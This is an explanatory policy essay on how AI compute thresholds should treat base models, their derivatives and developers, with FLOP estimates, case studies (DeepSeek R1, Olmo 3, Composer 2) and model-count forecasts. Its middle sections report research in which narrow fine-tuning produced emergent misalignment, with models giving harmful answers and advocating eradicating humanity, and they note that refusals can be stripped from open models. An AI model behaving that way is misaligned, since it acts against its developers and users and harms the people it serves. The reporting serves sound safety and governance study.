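# Should AI compute thresholds apply to models, model families or developers?

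## Compute thresholds and how one base model becomes many

Several AI laws attach duties to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The best-known threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 arithmetic operations, and US state laws use 10^26. A company whose model exceeds the threshold typically has to document the model, assess its risks and report serious incidents.

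A law that uses a compute threshold has to define what counts as one model. Developers rarely sell a large model in its original form. They turn it into a chat assistant and a reasoning model, and release a new version every few months. Other firms then adapt these models further. These products can share nearly all of their training. Legislators can apply the duties to each model, to a family of related models, or to the developer.

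### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them gradually as the model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that this takes. It is a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP, so performing 10^25 FLOP in a week would take more than 50,000 of these chips.

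For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The research group Epoch AI explains the 6 on the *Estimation* page of its model database documentation. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

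For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, P should include only the active parameters. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates 32 billion, so counting them all would inflate the estimate more than thirtyfold. A developer can also estimate compute from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%.

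Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pre-training, the large first stage on broad data that gives a model its general abilities, because known scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, later training was usually around 1% of the total at the time, and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be very burdensome. The AI Act instead counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would go further, counting the whole project, including discarded branches and the training of any "teacher" model. The Commission excludes both the teacher's training and exploratory research that produces only lessons for the engineers.

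Choices about what compute to count can matter far more than estimation error. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the chip time used in the full development of Olmo 3, a set of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of that time, which a count of the final runs alone would miss.

### Why legislators use compute as a filter

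The case for compute thresholds rests largely on timing. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, using the planned size of the model and its data, so a regulator can ask for security measures while the model is still being trained. Tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until the model is finished, and user counts have to wait until it is released.

Heim and Koessler add several other advantages. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model, which serves the threshold's purpose. Compute also tracks cost. At the 2024 prices they use, a 10^25 run cost about $7 million in chip time and a 10^26 run about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

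Training compute is only indirectly linked to risk. More compute predictably lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. All three steps are loose, and the two researchers call the result "a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore want to use compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reached much the same view, with more reservations, concluding that thresholds may work best as an easy first screen "if training compute thresholds are used at all".

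*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance, which supports using a compute threshold to catch frontier models, but it explained only 32% of the variation across the whole sample. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Some of that spread probably comes from fine-tuning, because the study estimated compute from parameters and tokens, and fine-tuning barely changes that estimate. Compute alone may therefore fail to distinguish two derivatives of the same base model.

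Training-compute thresholds also leave out compute spent after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model that samples many answers or reasons at length might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. It still treats training compute as a useful initial screen.

Another problem is that developers could split up a model's training to avoid a threshold. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on how to define frontier AI, compare compute thresholds with the US rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones. Casper and colleagues point out that if a law ignored the compute behind freely available models, a developer could openly release a half-finished base model and then leave its compute out of the count for the finished product.

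### How one base yields other models

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a shorter stage on selected material such as mathematics and code, and a final stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the one base model into several different models.

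Most branches start with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests with good responses. A second stage uses pairs of better and worse answers. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct solution. Olmo 3 Instruct went through these stages to give short, direct replies, while Olmo 3 Think learned to write out long reasoning before it answers. A third line, RL-Zero, skips the earlier stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied 13 saved versions of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all from the same pre-training run: one base model, three from the Think branch, three from the Instruct branch and six RL-Zero models.

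Some branches take much more compute than others. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues recorded 1,120,912 chip-hours for the shared base, 7,128 more for Instruct (0.6% of the base) and 96,561 more for Think (8.6%). Chips often sit idle during reinforcement learning, so Think's share of the FLOP is probably smaller than its share of the chip-hours. Even so, the old 1% rule of thumb fits Instruct, the chat model, much better than Think, the reasoning model.

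Periodic updates add more versions. After the first release, the institute trained the large Think model further with reinforcement learning and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

Other derivatives need little or no training. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, most often through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so the result has more than one parent model. The Olmo team used merging within a single project when it ran the middle stage of the larger model's training twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models.

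Such variants multiply quickly once the weights are public. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found 146 derivatives of a single Granite 3.1 model from IBM. The study could identify only derivatives whose uploaders had documented the parent model.

Distillation fits the family tree least well. A "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and may never use the teacher's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, treats a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. By that definition, a student with its own pre-training run is unrelated to its teacher, even though much of its ability may come from the teacher. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6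 million left out the cost of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

Outside firms can do any of this, and some now do it on a large scale. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training on a mix of data dominated by code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a Cursor executive put the base model's share of the final compute at about a quarter. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor said its own additional training made up 85% of the compute budget, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. On those figures, Cursor did several times as much training as the original developer, so a rule that assumes downstream changes are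 minor does not fit this case.

### Which unit should carry the duties

Casper and colleagues note that two models that differ by a little fine-tuning will often, but not always, behave alike, and that it may be impractical to put both through the same requirements. They suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" rather than individual models, but they do not work out the details.

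If every derivative counts as a model, a developer with 13 versions of one base model would write 13 sets of documents and run the same expensive tests 13 times, mostly with the same results. The regulator would have to read all the documents and could easily miss a real change. If no derivative counts, the last examination happens before training is finished, so a later round that adds a dangerous skill, or stops the model from refusing dangerous requests, may go unexamined.

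As a middle option, Heim and Koessler propose skipping minor variants and testing enhanced versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new model family. This is sensible, but it depends heavily on the definition of "family", which has two common meanings.

A model family can be the set of models that come from one pre-training run (a family by descent) or the set that a company sells under one name (a family by brand). The 7-billion and 32-billion Olmo 3 models are one family by brand but two by descent, since each size had its own pre-training run. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 are one family by descent but two by brand. Descent is the better guide to what models have in common, but outsiders may not know it. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection after users found traces of it. Everyone can see a model's brand, but the company can change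 it at any time.

A single model is the most precise unit for a threshold, but models multiply faster than model families or developers. The developer is the most stable unit, and a rule aimed at it can cover work that never becomes a product, but a company's size or spending is a poor guide to which of its models deserve attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considered generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". A developer-level rule also has to define "developer". Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot divide a project to stay under a limit.

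### The example family

We can compare the rules by applying them to the same seven fictional models. Firm A trains Base, tunes it into the assistant Chat, and later updates that to Chat 1.1. It also gives Chat a long course of reinforcement learning to make Reason. Mini is a small model with its own pre-training run, partly on private data that Reason generated, and costs only $6 million in total. Firm A sells these five models under one brand. A company that supplies software to clinics fine-tunes Chat to make Clinic, and Firm D continues training Base to make Extended. Both companies use their own brands.

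| Model | Made by | Starting point | Compute added (FLOP) | Total, with all earlier training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Firm A | none | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 |
| Chat | Firm A | Base | 10^24 | 9.1×10^25 |
| Chat 1.1 | Firm A | Chat | 10^23 | 9.11×10^25 |
| Reason | Firm A | Chat | 2×10^25 | 1.11×10^26 |
| Mini | Firm A | none; learns from Reason's outputs | 4×10^24 for pre-training, 2×10^24 for generating data | 6×10^24 |
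| Clinic | Clinic supplier | Chat | 10^21 | about 9.1×10^25 |
| Extended | Firm D | Base | 4×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 |

The proportions are within the range of real practice. Chat adds about 1% to Base's compute, close to the figure for Olmo 3 Instruct. Reason adds 22% to Chat, a larger increase than Olmo 3 Think's. Extended adds 44% to Base, well below what Cursor reported for Composer 2. Clinic adds about 0.001% to Chat.

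Grouping the models by descent gives two families: Base with its five descendants, and Mini alone. Grouping them by brand gives three, and puts Mini with the rest of Firm A's models. The seven models' compute totals also overlap heavily, because six of them include the same 9×10^25 FLOP. The totals add up to 6.1×10^26 FLOP, although the three firms together performed only about 1.57×10^26.

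## How much derivatives differ from their base: reasoning models and narrow fine-tunes

Treating Base and its five descendants as one model makes sense only if testing one of them gives a good idea of the others. The compute a derivative adds is an easy but imperfect guide to this. Chat 1.1, for example, adds about 0.1% to Chat's compute. Many derivatives that add so little compute also add little risk, but some reasoning models gain a lot of ability from a little extra training, and some narrow fine-tunes behave differently after a few thousand examples.

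### A reasoning model for 5% more chip time

DeepSeek published enough about two of its models to show how much compute a derivative took and how much it improved on its base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6PD formula, that took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Pre-training used 2,664,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, and extending the model to longer documents used another 119,000. Turning this base into the chat model V3 used only 5,000.

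DeepSeek then used the same base to make R1, a reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base, rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. This produced an experimental model called R1-Zero and took 101,000 chip-hours. Creating fine-tuning data took 5,000 more, and training R1 took 41,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours is 5.3% of the chip-hours DeepSeek had used on the base.

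The share of FLOP is probably smaller than the share of hours. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. On those assumptions, R1's hours come to between 3×10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1–3% of V3's pre-training. Before DeepSeek released its figures, Epoch AI had estimated the first round of reinforcement learning at 6.1×10^23 FLOP, which another of its articles gave as about 20% of pre-training. That estimate assumed 1,024 problems per training step and 64 attempts at each. DeepSeek later reported 32 problems and 16 attempts, so the 20% figure is far too high.

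For this modest outlay, R1 improved enormously at some tasks and hardly at all at others:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students (% correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming contests (% of human participants beaten) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions (% correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs (% solved) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
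| MMLU, broad academic knowledge (% correct) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions about format (% correct) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The effect of reinforcement learning is clearest in R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain such gains, because on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3's training data ended, V3 scored 43.2% and R1 78.8%. The comparison with V3 may understate the gain, because DeepSeek had already used outputs from an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning.

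This case arguably supports grouping models by descent. DeepSeek concluded that the base already had much of the potential and that reinforcement learning brought it out. Epoch AI similarly thought that most of the difficulty was in having a good base model. But a regulator who tested V3 at its release in December 2024 would have badly underestimated the model that DeepSeek released from the same base the next month.

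Compute thresholds would not have helped, because V3 and R1 both fall well below 10^25 FLOP, and R1's added compute is far short of the one-third mark that EU guidance uses for changes by outside firms. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on pre-training scale would no longer reflect capability as companies turned to reasoning. Counting post-training compute, as the EU does, only partly solves the problem when the amount is as small as R1's. It works better for derivatives with as much added training as Composer 2.

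Distillation can take even less compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of which contained step-by-step reasoning. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and the models trained on them two or three times. Fine-tuning the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, therefore took about 4–5×10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the roughly 6×10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI's comparison with V3 implies for its pre-training. DeepSeek reports that the distilled models outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions.

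R1 was also less safe than V3 by DeepSeek's own measure. The company wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. Without an external filter, V3 gave unsafe answers 17.6% of the time and R1 25.2%. The rise was concentrated in questions about illegal activity and harm to people, while answers about discrimination hardly changed. With DeepSeek's filter on, the rates fell to 5.3% and 8.5%. The filter is part of DeepSeek's online service, so anyone who downloads the weights has to build their own.

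### Narrow fine-tunes that change behaviour elsewhere

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated eradicating humanity. They called this "emergent misalignment". A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers and users.

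The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, and it is still striking for so little training. Their replication used 5,400 code examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is less than a millionth of V3's pre-training data, and a fine-tune of that size would add a similarly tiny share of compute.

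Both teams trained a control model on secure code. Betley and colleagues saw the misalignment only after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the gap between the insecure-code model and its control, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training a little. They replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. On a ten-point alignment scale, the insecure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points below its control in one run and 4.4 in the other. For Qwen3-235B, the gaps were 1.0 and 1.2 points.

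Both of these models have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models the effect grew with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no such pattern. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested each on about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, excluding items on the subject of the fine-tuning. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and about 0.2 for four smaller Qwen and Gemma models, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

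The two studies conflict less than they seem. All the models Domingues and colleagues tested have 70 billion parameters or fewer, below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. The result also depends on the test and the training data. After training on insecure code, these models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, but discrimination shifted by 0.18 on the wider test. Training on sycophantic or made-up answers produced average shifts of just over 0.3, more than twice as large as those from incorrect financial advice. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean that the model is robust, because the fine-tuning method changed only part of its unusual architecture.

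Other 2026 results also suggest that the choice of data matters a lot. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested versions of a model fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material to produce emergent misalignment, which gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared original, secure-code and insecure-code versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the still larger Qwen3.5. Alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code.

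A good safety result for the base model offers little reassurance about its derivatives. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more, although they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the pre-training data. Even the version with the least initial misalignment developed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

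Any single rate should be treated with caution. The same paper cites another study of open models in which misalignment stayed well under 1%. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that fine-tuning on harmless but odd data also produced misaligned answers, at rates of 5.9% after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Those rates are close to the 4.0% that another group measured after training on insecure code. Some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may therefore be a reaction to unusual data of any kind. A regulator's check for malicious training data would miss misalignment that arises from harmless data.

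Developers can often prevent the problem by stopping training early. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the performance on the task. But a developer has to be looking for the problem to do this, and a small firm adapting a model for its own business may not be.

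Repairing a model afterwards is less reliable. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took models fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them further on benign examples. After 10,000 of these, a GPT-4o version gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of the standard questions, but a low rate of misalignment remained when prompts resembled the original coding data. A derivative could therefore pass a standard safety test and still misbehave in the setting where people use it.

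### The worst case for an open model

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot inspect every derivative that others make. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the worst derivatives could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas of misuse that concerned them most.

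Overall, the modified model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below "High" capability in its safety framework. In a separate set of biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. Compared with the open models then available from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI had not modified those models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

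The study suggests that even determined fine-tuning had a limited effect on this base's dangerous capabilities at that time. This is evidence for examining a base model once on behalf of its derivatives, provided the examination covers what others could turn it into. The result does not carry over to a stronger base. It also does not cover much heavier modification, because the team assumed a modifier with money and skill who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. Firm D, which adds 44% to Base's compute, might well fall outside that assumption.

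Wallace and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that outsiders can remove an open model's refusals without reducing its capabilities. How often the released version refuses dangerous requests is therefore a poor guide to how its derivatives will respond. The researchers did not look for unintended changes such as emergent misalignment.

### Compressed copies and routine fine-tunes

Most of the experiments so far set out to change a model, often for the worse. Routine adaptation usually changes it much less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes it as generally accepted that fine-tuning usually does not significantly raise general capabilities, though it can make a large difference on narrow tasks. Its examples are older models such as Flan and Minerva. R1 is an obvious exception, though it gained only about two points in general knowledge.

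More recent evidence comes from the controls in the misalignment studies. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. These models showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Even the models trained on bad answers mostly kept their abilities. For six of those eight models, average scores on three standard tests moved by less than two percentage points.

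Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which benign fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5% in one class of models. Fine-tuning can also change a single behaviour that matters a great deal in the setting where the model is used. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. If the same happened to Clinic, tests of broad knowledge or weapons-related abilities could easily miss it.

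Compression should change a model least of all, since it adds no training. There is little direct evidence on how compressed copies behave, but it mostly fits that expectation. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) compressed fine-tuned models that had picked up a preference for pandas, using two methods that store each weight in 4 bits rather than 16. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, but one strengthened the preference and the other weakened it. In one comparison, the share of panda answers fell from 53–56% to 41–42%, while the original model stayed at about 17%.

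A liking for pandas is harmless, and the fine-tuned models kept most of it, so a full risk assessment for every compressed copy would be disproportionate. But the result supports repeating a few behavioural checks on the version people will use, especially if compression might weaken a trait that developers added for safety.

### What compute predicts about a derivative

Added compute roughly indicates how much ability a derivative may have gained. A developer that uses another 20% of the original compute for reinforcement learning, as Firm A does for Reason, probably expects a substantial improvement, so a regulator has good reason to reassess the model. A small addition is much weaker evidence of a small gain. R1 and the distilled Llama model both improved a lot with little added compute, which can happen particularly when the base has unused potential or a stronger model supplies the training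 data.

Compute barely predicts changes in behaviour. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, each harmful fine-tune used the same prompts and settings as its benign control, and therefore about the same compute, yet only the harmful fine-tunes made the models markedly worse. Lowering a threshold cannot separate such pairs and would only bring in more harmless models.

Clinic's fine-tuning adds about 0.001% to Chat's compute, some thirty times the share estimated above for the insecure-code dataset. Yet Clinic is probably very similar to Chat, because its supplier presumably trained it on sensible medical material. This judgment depends on the content of the training data, which can't be inferred from a compute figure.

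A study for the European Commission, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways regulators might measure such changes. They could test the original and modified models and compare either their capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Or they could predict the change from indirect measures such as the fine-tuning method, the amount of data and the compute. Prediction takes fewer resources, but experiments are needed to establish how well each measure tracks changes in behaviour.

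Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that would let a developer predict, before release, how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model and plan safeguards accordingly. They doubt that one will appear soon. The gpt-oss study is a partial substitute because it estimates a worst case by experiment for two kinds of capability. For behaviour, the practical option is to test the derivative itself under conditions close to real use. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how large a difference should make a derivative a new model.

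## How many models the thresholds catch, and how descent can be proved

Whether to treat a derivative as a new model or group it with its base matters more as the number of models grows. Forecasts put the number of separately trained models above the EU's threshold at 100 to 300 by the end of 2028, excluding most derivatives.

### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the world's total AI compute and worked down to individual models, because they expected the total to be a strong constraint and fairly easy to forecast. They used 296 entries for 2017–2023 from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

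They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed projection of chip supply and use, and 6.3, the historical growth in training compute. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they admit is subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, running models and other work.

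Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Historically, models in each tenfold size band have together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the band below. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5×10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of that year's training compute, or 1.22×10^26 FLOP, and those in the next band down used 8.6%. The top band's compute would have been enough for two models the size of Gemini Ultra or 24 at the bottom of the band. Kumar and Manning therefore drew model sizes at random within each band until they had used up its compute, and counted the models above each threshold.

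They ran this calculation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. For example, they varied the largest model's share of a year's training compute between about 5% and 50%. The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
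| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The medians for 10^26 in 2026–2028 are almost the same as those for 10^25 in 2024–2026. On this forecast, raising a threshold tenfold would delay the growth in the number of models it catches by only about two years.

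Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the check is weaker support than a test on new data would be. The split between training and other uses is also very uncertain. They cite another model, from Epoch AI, in which training's share is 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

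Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a separate forecast that starts from investment in the largest training run and reaches similar numbers in the short term. Its median forecast is around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By the start of 2030, the median is over 200.

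### What the counts include

Epoch AI also keeps a list of actual models above 10^25 FLOP, whose newest entries date from mid-2025. It has 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch AI believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The count of 33 is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so the forecast for this threshold was on track. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Two is too few to judge the forecast for the higher threshold, and the list ends too early to test the forecasts for 2026.

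Even the count of 33 is approximate. Epoch AI rates only nine of the compute estimates as high-precision. It based many of the others on benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested the method on models with known compute.

In its forecast, Epoch AI tries to count each base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. This avoids counting potentially many post-trained variants that are hard to track, though Epoch AI accepts that some of them could be significant in their own right. The rule is hard to apply when a company does not disclose which base model it used. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 probably use a base at least as capable as GPT-4o, yet it lists all three separately. If they do share a base, the same family appears on the list three times.

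If inherited training compute counts, six of the seven models in the example family exceed 10^25 FLOP, all except Mini. Under Epoch AI's rule, probably only Base would count, or two models if Firm D's further pre-training of Extended is treated as a new run. Reason and Extended also exceed 10^26 FLOP if inherited compute counts, but no single training run is that large.

Kumar and Manning note that the number of models under the EU's rules could be higher than their estimates because they do not account for modifications by other companies. It could also be lower, because their totals include models available only outside the EU and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. Counting variants separately could easily change the total more than either correction. If each of the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026 had 13 versions, as the smaller Olmo 3 does, a law that counted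 every version would cover about 1,000.

### Thresholds that move with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest model trained so far. For example, a regulator could note the largest model at the start of each quarter and cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this rule would catch 14–16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest model's compute would reduce that to 6–8 a year. The numbers stay steady because the threshold rises with the largest models.

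This suits the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that recommends using compute to pick out the 10–20 most advanced models. Using compute to track a fixed level of capability becomes harder over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the study also recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The reviews would matter more than the increase, since Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 24 models will already exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026.

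Kumar and Manning point out that whether a relative threshold makes sense depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack can still do so after a competitor trains a larger one. A relative threshold is easier to defend if the main concern is unfamiliar abilities, which are likely to appear first in the largest models. But it would require a reliable figure for the largest model's compute, which companies often keep secret.

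Moving the threshold doesn't settle what counts as one model. If Extended were the largest model in the world, the threshold would be 1.3×10^25 FLOP and would catch the same six members of the example family as before. One problem Erben and colleagues list with compute thresholds is that frequent updates, particularly OpenAI's, make it increasingly hard to tell new models from modified versions.

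### The scale of the open-weight ecosystem

Hugging Face shows how quickly derivatives can accumulate. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported over 300,000 model repositories on the site in August 2023. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 555,755 in March 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reported 1.86 million in 2025.

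These totals include small models of every kind. The most downloaded one in the 2025 study detects explicit images. But some open models are large enough to matter for compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP. If a law counts inherited compute and treats every derivative as a model, each fine-tuned or compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B, even one a hobbyist made in an afternoon, is above the EU threshold.

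Liu (2025), in *Fine-Tuning*, grouped 63,767 models on Hugging Face into 14,581 families, an average of 4.4 models each. Larger families had fewer downloads per model, which suggests that many of their members have few users.

Some families are much larger and deeper than the average. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives, but only 18 were made directly from it, five of them fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies. All the rest came from two of the fine-tunes, over five generations. Other lines on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

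Information about a model gets lost as others build on it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that a parent's model card, the page that documents it, was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording indicated that they were generated automatically. The licence changed in 15% of parent–child pairs, usually to a less restrictive one and sometimes apparently against the original terms. A regulator therefore can't assume that the original developer's warnings and conditions will reach the people who use a distant derivative.

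Merging models could eventually make families by descent useless as a legal category. Merging is still much rarer than fine-tuning, but every merge joins two lines of descent. The same study suggests that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site could end up in one connected network. A family rule would then need a way to divide the network, such as a minimum share of inherited compute.

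### Testing descent from the weights

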